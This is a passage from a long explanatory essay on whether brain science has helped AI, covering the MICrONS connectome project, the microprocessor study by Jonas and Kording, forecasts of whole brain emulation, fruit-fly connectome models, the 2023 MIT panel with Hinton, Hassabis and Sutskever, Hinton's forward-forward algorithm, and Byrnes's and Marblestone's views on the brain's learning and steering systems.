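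MICrONS had more modest goals for biology and more specific ones for AI. It was a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies. IARPA's early programme page, *Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS)*, said the programme would "revolutionize machine learning by reverse-engineering the algorithms of the brain". IARPA wanted programs that could recognise an object in an image after seeing few examples, as human analysts can. Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"* reported that three teams would share the work. The Allen Institute in Seattle received $18.7 million of the money to work with Baylor College of Medicine and Princeton University on reconstructing the connections between neurons.

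Researchers at Baylor recorded neurons in a mouse's visual cortex while the animal watched videos. The Allen Institute then cut the same tissue into thousands of extremely thin slices and photographed them with electron microscopes. A group at Princeton used convolutional neural networks, whose design was partly inspired by the visual cortex of cats, to trace each cell from slice to slice.

The teams published their main results in *Nature* in April 2025. The map contains more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses. IARPA counts about 100,000 of the cells as neurons. The teams also recorded the activity of an estimated 75,000 neurons, so researchers can compare what a neuron responds to with the cells it connects to. A whole mouse brain has roughly 700 times as many neurons as the map.

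Zhuokun Ding and colleagues used the data to test a rule already known from smaller samples, that neurons that respond to similar features are more likely to connect. They found that it holds across layers and areas of the visual cortex, even after allowing for how close the cells' branches come to each other. They also trained artificial networks with internal loops on a simple task, and these developed the same pattern. Cutting connections between similar units hurt the networks' performance more than cutting random ones. This may be a small principle that brains and machines share, but the artificial networks learned it by themselves, so engineers gain little from building it in.

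Casey Schneider-Mizell and colleagues found that inhibitory neurons, which reduce the activity of other cells, inhibit particular types of cell rather than everything nearby. Another group trained a large artificial network on recordings from many mice and used it to predict how neurons would respond to new kinds of video. That model is useful for planning experiments, but it also illustrates Arbib's worry that a model can predict what neurons do without explaining it.

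IARPA's *MICrONS* claims that in mid-2019 the programme showed for the first time that an algorithm informed by neuroscience could outperform the state of the art, and that by the end its teams had delivered algorithms that coped better with noise in difficult images. IARPA does not name the algorithms or the tests, and as the programme's funder it has an interest in reporting success.

A 2019 paper by Zhe Li, Andreas Tolias and colleagues in the programme gives an idea of what such an algorithm can do. The researchers showed mice thousands of pictures and measured which pairs caused similar activity in the visual cortex. They then trained an image-recognition network in the usual way, but penalised it if it represented two pictures very differently when they had caused similar activity in the mice's brains. On images with added noise, this network made fewer errors than one trained without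 the penalty.

The transfer from neuroscience to AI can be traced here, but a 2023 study by several of the same researchers makes it look less impressive. They suspected that the network had learned from the mouse data to rely more on coarse patterns than on fine detail, which noise easily spoils. Blurring the images before giving them to an ordinary network also made it more robust, and an engineer could have tried that without mouse data. The 2019 method also relied on recordings of activity, not on the map of connections that made MICrONS expensive.

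No leading AI system is known to use an algorithm from the programme. IARPA asked for proposals in 2015, two years before the transformer appeared. By the time the full data came out, language models had been improving for years through scaling. Learning from as few examples as people need, IARPA's original interest, remains an open problem. The map itself is a success, but the outcome seems to support Legg's doubt in 2009 that wiring data alone would be very enlightening.

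### A microprocessor as a test of neuroscience's methods

Researchers may still learn more from the map as they analyse it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether better data would be enough by applying neuroscience's methods to a device that engineers already understand completely. They chose the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed it under a microscope, worked out how all 3,510 transistors connect and written a program that simulates each one. The simulated chip ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, which Jonas and Kording treated as an animal's behaviours. They could record everything the simulated chip did, which produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second.

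They also knew what a good explanation of the chip looks like. The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out and stores the result. If the instruction is to add two numbers, the chip uses a circuit made of one-bit adders, which consist of logic gates, each made of a few transistors.

| Method | What it found | What it missed or got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sort transistors by their connections | Several "types", some with a real role such as storing a bit | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
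| Break one transistor at a time | 1,560 that every game needs and 186 that only one game needs | No transistor is specialised for a game; they are parts of general circuits such as adders |
| Compare a transistor's activity with the brightness of the last pixel drawn | A few with a strong preference for certain brightnesses | These transistors have no direct role in setting the brightness |
| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms that look like brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
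| Use one region's past activity to predict another's | Some true influences, such as that of the chip's small number stores on the part that accumulates results | In one game, the influence in the opposite direction |
| Summarise all the activity in six patterns | The chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | How the chip processes information |

The results are disturbing because they look like published findings about brains. A neuroscientist who found 186 such cells in an animal might well have reported finding Donkey Kong neurons. None of the methods revealed the adder or the cycle of fetching and executing instructions. *Neuroscience needs behavior* calls the outcome sobering and uses it to argue that researchers should study an animal's behavior carefully before they look for its causes in neurons.

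In a comment quoted on Slashdot, the machine-learning researcher Gaël Varoquaux offered a reasonable defence of the methods, arguing that this chip is about as different from a brain as it could be. It does one thing at a time, and a single broken transistor can stop it, while brains work in parallel and often survive damage. Jonas and Kording concede much of this and advise scepticism about generalising from processors to brains. But they think some differences should have made the chip easier to analyse, because it has no randomness and far fewer kinds of parts.

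Jonas and Kording also ran their experiments at a disadvantage, because the chip was only starting up each game, which involves many computations at once. Neuroscientists try to design tasks that isolate one ability. Hubel and Wiesel, for example, got results by showing cats single bars and spots. Jonas and Kording agree that they would have learned more from breaking transistors if they could have made the chip repeat the same sum.

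Trained neural networks may be a fairer comparison to the brain than a chip is, because they acquire their organisation by learning, as brains partly do. Similar methods have worked better on these networks, for example when Anthropic's researchers searched for a global workspace in Claude. They had complete access to the model, but they also started with a theory.

Jonas and Kording reach a similar conclusion about their chip. If they had known that processors contain adders, they could have searched for one. Their experiment is good evidence that these methods don't produce a theory on their own, but much weaker evidence about how well the methods can test one.

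### Copying a brain without understanding it

The simulated chip played Donkey Kong even though the analysis failed to explain how. The simulation needed only a complete list of connections and a correct description of what a transistor does. Whole brain emulation would copy a brain in the same way, without revealing any principle of intelligence. Lincoln Cannon made this point in his reply to Allen, arguing that the singularity doesn't depend on understanding the brain. Markram hoped the simulation would produce the understanding, but his critics thought he needed some understanding first to know what to simulate.

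Emulation needs more than a connectome, however. Suppose a neuron receives signals from two others. If one signal is enough to make it fire, it computes "or", and if it needs both, it computes "and". The connectome looks the same either way. Engineers know how a transistor responds to its inputs, but neurons come in thousands of types, and nobody has measured how each type responds.

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986, but nobody has emulated the worm in the forty years since. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and two colleagues at Princeton reported that when they stimulated its neurons one at a time, the signals often spread differently from what the map predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with.

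### Forecasts of whole brain emulation

Several people expected emulation much sooner. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wrote in a technical roadmap that it should be possible to emulate a human brain before the middle of this century, if modelling the electrical behaviour of neurons is enough. Whether it is enough is still not known. In 2011 David Dalrymple, who was planning to record from every neuron in the worm, wrote that he would be extremely surprised if emulating it were still an unsolved problem in 2020. The problem was still unsolved that year.

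For *What are memories made of?* (2025), Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed neuroscientists between August and October 2024. They defined an emulation as a digital copy that reproduces a brain's internal causes and effects so closely that its behaviour is indistinguishable from the original's. Respondents gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone would have emulated at least one member of each species. The table shows the median answers.

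| Species | Neurons | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | About 86 billion | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

Brain size alone doesn't explain these dates. A mouse has over 200,000 times as many neurons as the worm, yet its median date is only 20 years later. A human has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse, and the median is 60 years later. Respondents may have thought that the hard part is learning to emulate any nervous system, or that researchers will never be able to experiment on living people as they do on mice. The answer options also jumped from 2095 to 2125, so a respondent whose best guess was 2105 had to choose one of those.

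The survey has other weaknesses. Among the neuroscientists its invitations reached, only 12% of the memory specialists and 7% of a larger group from computational neuroscience responded. About a quarter of the 312 respondents did not finish, and some described their answers as wild speculation. Kendziorra works at a foundation for biostasis, the preservation of people after death in the hope of reviving them, so he has a stake in the subject, although the invitation mentioned only memory.

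Respondents' answers about memory help to explain the late dates. About 70% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and in their strength, but respondents disagreed about how finely a brain would have to be measured to read a memory. Their median estimate was a 40% probability that an ideally preserved brain, plus general knowledge of the species' neurons, would be enough to make an emulation with the animal's memories. This rose to 62% if researchers had also recorded from that animal's cells while it was alive.

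The neuroscientists' median date for a human emulation is 2125. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 saw an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, 78 years earlier. If both groups are right, people will first build such machines by some means other than emulation. Emulation could arrive sooner than the neuroscientists expect if those machines help with the research, but Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues did not ask whether respondents had allowed for that.

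### The fruit-fly connectome and the first models built from it

In October 2024, while the survey was still open, the FlyWire consortium published the complete connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. It was the first such map for an animal that can see, walk and fly.

Philip Shiu and colleagues had already turned an earlier version of the map into a working model. They gave every neuron the same simple equation, in which the cell adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge and fires at a threshold. The number of synapses between two cells set the strength of their connection, and the chemical a cell releases determined whether it excited or inhibited others. When the researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the motor neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts, as it does in a real fly. The model also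 correctly predicted several neurons that flies need to start feeding.

The chip experiment and the worm gave reason to expect a worse result, since the model ignores nearly all the differences between neurons. But feeding relies on a short, innate path from sensation to movement. The model has no memory of its own, and the survey's definition requires far more than one correct reflex.

Janne Lappalainen, Srinivas Turaga and colleagues combined a map of the connections between 64 types of cell in the fly's visual system with a guess that the circuit detects motion. They used backpropagation to find cell properties that let the network do this task. The activity of the model's neurons agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Knowing the task, which belongs to Marr's top level, provided much of the information missing from the map.

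In 2025, Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar examined the limits of maps more generally by creating pairs of artificial networks with identical connections but units with different properties. The two networks in a pair often behaved quite differently, but recordings from a small number of units were usually enough to correct the mismatch. A connectome therefore does not determine what a brain does, but it could greatly reduce the number of neurons that researchers have to record from. That strengthens the case for making connectomes cheaper, as the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone advocates.

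In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a video in which a model based on the fly's connectome controlled a simulated body that walked, groomed itself and fed. The model brain gave general commands, and separate software turned them into leg movements, so lifelike walking is not evidence that the brain model is accurate. Nobody has shown that the simulated fly behaves indistinguishably from a real one or learns as a real one does.

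The largest detailed simulations have used methods similar to Markram's but have not reached his goal. In November 2025, the Allen Institute and Japanese researchers used the Fugaku supercomputer to simulate an entire mouse cortex, with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. They had no complete map of a mouse's cortex, so they generated the connections from statistics about how its cell types usually connect. Researchers can use the resulting model of a typical mouse cortex to study how seizures or brain waves spread, but it doesn't contain any particular mouse's memories or skills.

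## The 2023 MIT panel on whether AI still needs brain science

Markram and the MICrONS teams collected data in the hope that a theory would follow, whereas the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM) at MIT made the theory its goal. At the centre's tenth anniversary in October 2023, its director, Tomaso Poggio, asked a panel whether neuroscience could still help AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a panellist who had helped to popularise backpropagation, said he had thought for 50 years that AI would work a bit better if it were a bit more like the brain, but that he "no longer really" believed it.

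### The centre and its goals

The centre grew out of a symposium that MIT held in May 2011 for its 150th anniversary. *Of minds and machines* (Hardesty and Trafton, 2011) describes the event as partly a launch party for MIT's Intelligence Initiative, which promised to "answer the cosmic question of just how intelligence works". According to Scientific American, Poggio told the audience that the problem of making an intelligent machine was still "wide open" and that it was time to try again. He thought that interest in AI infects scientists about every 25 years, like influenza. Earlier waves had come in the 1960s and around 1985, so a third was due.

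The third wave came close to when it was expected. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Speakers at the symposium had wanted to combine AI with neuroscience and cognitive science, but Hinton's group won by training a convolutional network, a design from the 1980s, with faster chips and more images.

The US National Science Foundation founded the centre in 2013 with $25 million over five years, and later renewed its support for another five. Poggio explained its mission at a public discussion the next year, transcribed in MIT CBMM's *The Road to Intelligence* (2014). The centre aimed to understand intelligence, replicate it in machines and find out how the brain produces the mind. It would measure progress by asking a system questions about a picture or video, such as who is there, what will happen next and what this girl is thinking about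 this boy. The system had to answer as well as a person, and the researchers also had to explain what neurons do when a person answers. AI models can now answer many such questions about pictures, but their developers didn't need to explain the neurons to build them.

Hinton also took part in the 2014 discussion. He compared neuroscience and AI to two ends of a bridge that would eventually snap together like magnets. He said everyone there believed that if people really understood the brain, they "could make devices that work really well". But he was already willing to make a program either more or less like the brain, depending on which worked better.

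Hinton was also less interested than his hosts in a theory. When Poggio complained that nobody understood why deep networks work so well, Hinton asked whether there was any reason to expect that anyone could. He compared backpropagation to turbulence. Turbulence has simple equations, he said, and a simulation that uses them looks just like the real thing, so at one level there is nothing more to understand. Patrick Winston, who had directed MIT's AI laboratory for 25 years, said he would go and sell insurance if a simple backpropagation network explained everything. He hoped for more of what Marr called Type 1 problems, which have a clean theory.

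### Hinton's search for the brain's learning rule

Hinton told Synced (2021) that his main goal in life had been to understand how the brain works, and he called the technology that came out of the attempt a "useful spinoff". His profile at the Canadian research institute CIFAR describes his aim more specifically as discovering an efficient learning procedure and showing that the brain uses it to learn to see.

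He thought he had found the answer more than once. At a meeting in 2007, he recalled coming home about a year earlier and announcing that he had finally figured out how the brain works. His 15-year-old daughter replied, "Oh, Daddy, not again," according to Quanta Magazine (2021).

In an undated video clip titled *Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton also bets that one of the next big breakthroughs will be understanding the brain, though he doesn't give a year. He expects researchers to get close enough that "suddenly it all begins to click", thinks they may be quite close already, and hopes to live to see it. In the clip, he says that business as usual will take AI very far if hardware keeps improving for another 10 or 20 years. So he expects the discovery to help AI, but thinks AI can keep advancing without it.

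An undated University of Toronto interview, *U of T's Geoffrey Hinton*, shows how Hinton could come to doubt that brain science would help AI. He said researchers could then train networks with about a billion connections and would manage a trillion in five years, compared with about a thousand trillion in the brain by his figure. But he added that machines might have a better learning rule than the brain, in which case a trillion connections might be enough to exceed it.

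Hinton also tried to answer the objection that the brain lacks the backward connections needed for backpropagation. In 2020 he and four colleagues suggested that feedback from higher areas might shift a neuron's activity towards a better value. If the activity rises from 0.6 to 0.7, the difference of 0.1 can serve as the error signal, so the neuron needs no separate channel for errors. According to O'Reilly's *Geoff Hinton*, he also thought that understanding why neurons communicate in brief spikes could lead to AI systems that store more information more efficiently.

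### The forward-forward algorithm

In June 2022 Hinton discussed the differences between backpropagation and the brain, the function of sleep, and the need for "negative data" on *The Robot Brains Podcast* (2022). That December he published the forward-forward algorithm, a learning rule that replaces backpropagation's forward and backward passes with two forward passes, one with real data and one with false, or "negative", data. Each layer has its own goal. In his example, the network learns to recognise handwritten digits as follows.

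1. The program shows the network a picture of a 7 with the correct label, "7", coded into the corner of the image.
2. Each layer computes its "goodness", the sum of the squares of its units' activities, and adjusts its own connections to increase it.
3. The program shows a picture with a wrong label, such as a 7 labelled "4", and each layer adjusts its connections to reduce its goodness.
4. Before a layer passes its activities on, it rescales them to a standard overall size. Otherwise the next layer could copy the previous layer's verdict without learning anything new.
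5. To classify a new picture, the program tries all ten labels and chooses the one that gives the highest total goodness.

Suppose a layer has two units, whose activities are 2 and 1 for the correct label and 1 and 1 for a wrong one. The goodness is 2² + 1² = 5 in the first case and 1² + 1² = 2 in the second. The layer converts this into a probability *p* that the data are real by comparing it with a threshold *θ*:

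*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(goodness − *θ*)</sup>)

With *θ* = 3, *p* is 0.88 for the correct label and 0.27 for the wrong one. Training pushes the first number towards 1 and the second towards 0. The change to each connection depends only on locally available information: the activity of the two units it joins and the goodness of the layer. Hinton speculated that a brain might process real data while awake and false data during sleep.

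*Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) points out that the method in effect trains a series of shallow networks, one after another, rather than one deep network. This makes it simple, but early layers cannot learn to suit the later ones. On handwritten digits, Hinton's networks made about 1.4% errors, about the same as comparable networks trained with backpropagation. They did somewhat worse on small colour photographs. He wrote that the method was slower than backpropagation and unlikely to replace it where power is no constraint. He saw more promise in it as a model of the cortex and as a way to train very low-power hardware.

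Other researchers have developed Hinton's forward-forward algorithm further. *Extending the Forward Forward Algorithm* (2023) tested it on data other than images and found that it performed comparably to backpropagation. *The Trifecta* (2023) proposed three techniques for training deeper networks with it but left several questions open. A later variant by Papachristodoulou and colleagues doesn't use false examples, so it needs only one forward pass instead of two. In 2025, researchers were still working out how such networks behave during training (*The Forward-Forward Algorithm*). AI companies have continued to train their largest models with backpropagation, and nobody has shown that the cortex learns by Hinton's rule.

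### Why Hinton changed his mind

In spring 2023 Hinton was thinking about how to make AI use less energy. One option is analog hardware, in which the strength of a connection in the network is a physical property of the chip, such as how well it conducts electricity. Such chips can run on very little power, but no two are exactly alike, so a network trained on one cannot simply be copied to another. Digital chips use far more power but can run exact copies of the same network.

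He had what he called an epiphany while comparing the two. He told the panel that digital intelligence is probably "a better form of intelligence that couldn't evolve" because it needs so much energy (MIT CBMM, *CBMM10 Panel*, 2023). He had three reasons.

The first was copying. On the panel, Hinton said only that many copies of a model can behave identically. Pietro Perona of Caltech added that machines, unlike people, can pass on what they have learned as batches of parameters. Hinton made the full argument in lectures that year. Suppose two copies of a network train on different texts, and the first copy's text would raise the weight of a connection by 0.04 while the second's would lower it by 0.02. If both copies raise the weight by the average, 0.01, each learns from text that only the other has read. A thousand copies that read for one day and share their changes each gain nearly three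 years of experience.

This is a strong argument for digital hardware, but it has little bearing on whether engineers should imitate the brain's methods. They could also use digital chips to run a learning rule taken from the brain, and the copies could pool what they learned in the same way.

Hinton's second reason was that models trained with backpropagation store far more knowledge in each connection than brains do. The models are still somewhat smaller than brains, yet he loosely estimated that GPT-4 held about 10,000 times as much knowledge as a person. He concluded that backpropagation may be a better learning rule than the brain's, but conceded that the models may hold more knowledge just because they were trained on far more data than a person encounters.

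This alternative seems plausible given some round numbers. A brain with 100 trillion connections that lives for 2.5 billion seconds has 40,000 connections for every second of its life. A model with a trillion connections that trains on 10 trillion words has ten words for every connection. The model therefore has to compress what it reads, while the brain has many connections and little experience to store in them. The brain's rule could be better suited to having so little experience per connection and still store less in each one. A fair test would give both rules the same experience and the same number of connections.

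Hinton's third reason was about learning from few examples. He said people used to compare an MIT undergraduate with a network that started from nothing, which is unfair because the undergraduate already knows a great deal. He said the difference is much smaller when the student is compared with a large language model on a task that is new to both. He thinks people learn quickly because they have rich prior knowledge, which a machine can have too. He gave no measurements, and a language model needs an enormous amount of text to acquire its prior knowledge.

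Even a system that is better than the brain overall could borrow from it, and Hinton thought AI should still take one idea. The brain seems to have "fast weights", connection strengths that change temporarily as it deals with a particular situation. Today's chips are efficient because they load one set of connection strengths and apply it to many examples at once. Giving each example its own temporary strengths would remove that efficiency. Hinton expected fast weights to become practical with different hardware.

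He also gave neuroscience a lot of credit for its past contributions. Without it, he said, nobody would have thought it plausible that a big network of simple units could learn complicated things by changing its connection strengths. He described a smaller example from his own work, where engineers had for years used units with an S-shaped response that levels off at high input. Hugh Wilson and another colleague told Hinton that a better model of a neuron stays at zero until the input passes a threshold and then rises in a straight line. Networks with such units worked better. This is a clear but small transfer from neuroscience to AI, because it improved a component and did not provide a general principle of learning.

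### What Hinton thinks now

Hinton's change of mind also shortened his forecasts for AI. In May 2023 he told the *New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and that he no longer thought so. If digital networks already learn better than brains, engineers can build such machines without discovering how brains learn.

Poggio closed the panel by asking which neuroscience breakthrough could have a big impact on machine learning, and suggested the brain's learning rule. Hinton answered that he had always thought the brain must use some form of backpropagation, but now suspected it of "doing something dumber". He said that if a future GPT-20 could answer one question for him, he would ask whether the brain implements backpropagation. He was now hoping to learn about the brain from a machine, though in 2014 he had expected an understanding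 of the brain to come first and lead to better machines.

By contrast, The Indian Panorama's *AI scientists are producing new theories of how the brain learns* reports that as AI models have come to seem more humanlike, other scientists have begun to ask whether the brain might do something like backpropagation after all.

Zhao (2025) interviewed Hinton in December 2025 for *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. Hinton said his mission had always been to understand how the brain learns, and "I sort of failed at that." AI had given some insight into it, but at 77 he considered himself too old for research and saw his new mission as warning people about AI. He was still doing so in May 2026, when he returned to MIT to give the lecture "Are We Creating Alien Beings?", which covered how AI works and the risk that it takes over, according to MIT IMES's *Are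 we creating alien beings?* (2026). A few days later, Fortune (2026) quoted him as expecting AI to close the gap with Albert Einstein within about 20 years.

But Hinton does think AI has revealed one principle that brains and machines share. He told Zhao that people and language models both understand a sentence by attaching a long list of features to each word and letting the features interact to predict what comes next. On the panel he had said that we may not learn much about the brain from new developments in AI, and a little later that language models had contributed hugely to understanding language in the brain. He thought they had refuted the linguist Noam Chomsky's view that much of language is innate.

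The models do not fully support the second remark. They learn a language without an innate grammar, but from a very large amount of text. A child hears only a tiny fraction of that amount, so children may still rely on something innate.

### What Hassabis and Sutskever wanted from neuroscience

Demis Hassabis agreed with much of what Hinton said. He thought neuroscience had contributed a "soup of ideas" to AI more than particular algorithms, and that the peak of this inspiration had perhaps passed. He had realised this four or five years earlier, when larger models kept improving predictably. That was only a year or two after he and his DeepMind colleagues predicted that ideas from neuroscience would become increasingly indispensable.

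He also said that five years before the panel, he would have argued that a system needs a body, or at least a simulated world, to form abstract concepts. He had misjudged this, because systems could instead learn from the text that people had spent decades putting on the internet. He compared that text to the coal and oil that fuelled the Industrial Revolution. Without them, people would have had to jump straight to nuclear or solar power.

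Hassabis still thought that AI lacked some abilities, such as planning and memory for particular events, and that the brain might provide ideas for them. But he most wanted neuroscientists to contribute their methods of analysis, which he had already recommended in 2017. He said that AI is an engineering science, in which people have to build something before they can take it apart and study it. He praised Chris Olah's work at Anthropic on what happens inside language models and wanted about a hundred times as much of it. He also wanted tests of whether a model can deceive people, and thought all this was urgent because the models were becoming so powerful.

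He also criticised neuroscientists, saying he had seen no major leaps in their theories of learning and that they needed to ask better questions. A neuroscientist in the audience replied that some laboratories already used AI models to predict what the brain does and tested the predictions in experiments. But he said the field rewards laboratories for producing a result and explaining it, which discourages work on large shared tests.

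Ilya Sutskever, one of the two students who won the 2012 contest with Hinton, was then chief scientist at OpenAI. He thought there might be "one or two or three more" big ideas to borrow from the brain, comparable to the artificial neuron. But he said borrowing takes "great skill and incredible taste", because neuroscientists have collected a huge number of facts and it is hard to tell which are incidental. This is close to Gershman's objection that people need a theory to decide what to copy.

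Manolis Kellis, an MIT biologist in the audience, asked about the dozens of types of neuron in the brain. Hinton guessed that evolution had added them as little tricks over a long time. He said an intelligent system would need several types but probably not all of them, and that AI already had a little of this variety. Sutskever thought that researchers would probably find distinct types of neuron in a trained network too if they looked inside it.

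### Siegel and Perona on why intelligence is worth studying

David Siegel, who co-founded the hedge fund Two Sigma and had helped Poggio during the centre's planning, asked the audience to remember looking at the stars as children. He wanted a theory of intelligence for the same reason people study the universe, which is to know why they are here. He thought such a theory would probably help AI companies but wasn't sure, and said this didn't matter to him. He complained that research towards one gets very little money compared with other grand challenges.

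Siegel's position can't fail the way most of the failed forecasts did, because he doesn't promise a machine by any date. But if O'Leary is right about the Human Brain Project, research without such a promise is harder to fund.

He also suggested that some neuroscientists should study transformers first, because if researchers cannot work out what a transformer is doing, they have almost no chance of understanding the far more complicated brain. He thought AI might then help explain the brain.

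Perona wanted to start from simpler animals, such as worms, flies and mice. He argued that scientists usually study a phenomenon in its simplest form first, and that each species has evolved its own compromise between energy use, performance and adaptability. He worried that the field had become too absorbed in language.

Hinton replied that he had once asked the psychologist Steven Pinker whether someone who understood everything about a rat would be more or less than halfway to understanding human intelligence. Hinton thought most biologists would say most of the way, but Pinker said much less than halfway. Perona called it a matter of taste, since nobody knows yet. But the answer affects the value of a map of mouse cortex and the claim by Zador and colleagues that matching animals is most of the work of building general AI.

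Perona also thought that a system that only predicts can rely on correlations, while one that acts has to understand causes, which it learns by experimenting. In 2023, he said, no machine came close to even "a lousy biologist" at designing an experiment. An audience member worried that AI had learned language before movement, the reverse of evolution's order, and mentioned the sea squirt, which swims until it finds a rock to settle on and then digests its own brain. Hassabis and Sutskever both expected robots to improve greatly within a few years through more data and better simulations, so they did not think AI needed to follow evolution's order.

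### Volta's battery and Maxwell's equations

Poggio argued for theory by comparing AI to electricity. Alessandro Volta built the first battery in 1800, when nobody understood what electricity was. By Poggio's account, electric motors, generators and telegraph lines followed within 20 years. James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism came much later and "contributed even more to powering the revolution". Poggio suggested that AI is now at a stage between Volta's battery and Maxwell's theory.

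| Year | What people built or found | What they understood |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | Volta's battery, which chemists soon used to split water | Volta's own explanation was wrong in important respects |
| 1820–21 | A current that moves a compass needle; a wire that circles a magnet | André-Marie Ampère began to work out the forces between currents |
| 1831–32 | Electricity from a moving magnet; the first generators | Michael Faraday's experiments on induction; Ohm's law, from 1827 |
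| 1839–44 | Telegraph lines in Britain and the United States | The same partial laws |
| 1865 | | Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism |
| 1887–88 | Radio waves, which Heinrich Hertz produced in his laboratory | Maxwell's theory had predicted them |

Poggio had the order right but put the dates too early. Generators took about 30 years and telegraph lines nearly 40. The error matters because people learned a lot in those extra years. Faraday's discovery led directly to the generator, so engineers had useful partial laws long before they had a complete theory.

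Sutskever told the panel that very precise theory is unlikely for systems as complex as neural networks, but that rougher theory about how to scale up a network's parameters and keep its activity in a sensible range is already extremely useful. The telegraph shows why such theory becomes more valuable as systems grow. In the 1850s William Thomson calculated that the delay on an undersea cable grows with the square of its length. The electrician in charge of the first Atlantic cable rejected this analysis and tried to force signals through with high voltage, and the cable failed within weeks in 1858.

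If AI follows the same pattern as electricity, useful machines will come first, partial laws will improve them, and a full theory will later make possible something that trial and error would probably not have found, as Maxwell's did with radio. The comparison doesn't settle when, because the date depends on which AI milestone is treated as the equivalent of Volta's battery. Maxwell published 65 years after the battery, and the same gap would put the theory in 2077 if counted from the 2012 contest, or in 2023 if counted from the perceptron, a simple neural network from 1958.

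The comparison also suggests a smaller role for biology than Poggio might like. Volta built his battery during an argument with Luigi Galvani about why frogs' legs twitch when they touch metal, and he likened the battery to the electric organ of a fish. Biology therefore helped start the electrical revolution, much as it helped start neural networks, but Maxwell did not need to study animals to develop his theory. The theory of intelligence might likewise come from experiments on machines.

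Poggio gave an example of what such a theory might explain. A table that lists the right output for eight inputs, each with ten possible values, needs 10<sup>8</sup>, or 100 million, entries, and every further input multiplies that by ten. Neural networks avoid this problem even with thousands of inputs. In his own research, Poggio has proposed that they can do so because many useful functions are built from simpler ones that each depend on only a few inputs. If the eight inputs can be combined in pairs, and the results paired again until one output remains, seven tables of 100 entries each are enough, or 700 entries in total. This would be a principle at Marr's top level. It came from mathematics and the study of artificial networks, and it helps explain why networks that engineers had already built work.

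The comparison with electricity could fail, because intelligence may have no equivalent of Maxwell's equations. Poggio admitted on the panel that there may be no principles common to different intelligent systems, though he believes there are. Marr's example of a problem with no compact theory was protein folding. DeepMind's AlphaFold, a large trained network, now predicts the shapes of proteins very well, so engineers have largely solved that practical problem without finding such a theory.

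Theory also sometimes comes before the machine. Physicists explained fission in 1939 and used their calculations to build the first nuclear reactor in 1942. Hassabis's remark about coal is compatible with this happening in AI. Developers have made a lot of progress without a theory because people had already written so much text. If that supply runs short, or if more text stops helping, the next advance might depend on a theory. But the panellists did not agree that the theory would have to come from the brain.

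## Byrnes and Marblestone on AI built from the brain's design

Steven Byrnes, a physicist at the Astera Institute who has worked on AI safety since 2021, expects AI to fall short of people in important ways until somebody finds the brain's way of learning or reinvents it. He hopes this takes a long time, and he thinks nobody yet knows how to make such a system safe. Adam Marblestone, who used to work in DeepMind's neuroscience team, wants to map whole brains as soon as possible. He runs Convergent Research, which sets up non-profit science projects. Marblestone has adopted Byrnes's description of the brain, but they look for the missing idea in different parts of the brain.

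### A part that learns and a part that steers

Byrnes divides the brain into parts that learn from scratch and parts that don't. A part learns from scratch if it starts out like an empty memory or a neural network with random connections, and so does little that is useful until it has some experience. His chapter *Two subsystems*, revised in January 2026, assigns more than 90% of the brain to this "Learning Subsystem", including the cortex, the hippocampus and the cerebellum. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, is the "Steering Subsystem". Genes specify most of its wiring, and it supplies reflexes, drives and rewards.

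Genes also shape the learning part, but much as an engineer sets up a network before training it, by choosing the layers, the main connections and the learning rule. The steering part has its own sensory systems, including the superior colliculus, a small visual area in the brainstem that responds to movement, threats and faces before the cortex has learned what a face looks like.

Marblestone sets out the evidence in *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay in Asterisk. In 2023 Fei Chen and colleagues reported that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. For a neuron to connect to one particular partner without learning, the two cells need distinctive molecules to recognise each other, which makes them separate types. A region that learns can repeat a few types and form the right connections through experience. The number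 of cell types is therefore a rough measure of how much the genes specify in advance. But the hypothalamus also controls hunger, body temperature and hormones, and many of its cell types may do those jobs without training the cortex.

Songbirds are better evidence that a brain can produce elaborate training signals. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times, while its dopamine neurons signal whether each note came closer to the memorised song or strayed from it. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. The reward therefore depends on both a learned memory and the social situation, as Byrnes's model requires.

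### Why the algorithm might be simple

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argued that language models lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", which he thinks is the learning algorithm of the cortex. The human cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and the whole design has to fit into a small genome. Little evolution separates people from chimpanzees, yet people invented farming, science and rockets, which their ancestors didn't need on the savannah. Byrnes infers that one general algorithm does all this, since evolution had no chance to produce a separate one for each task.

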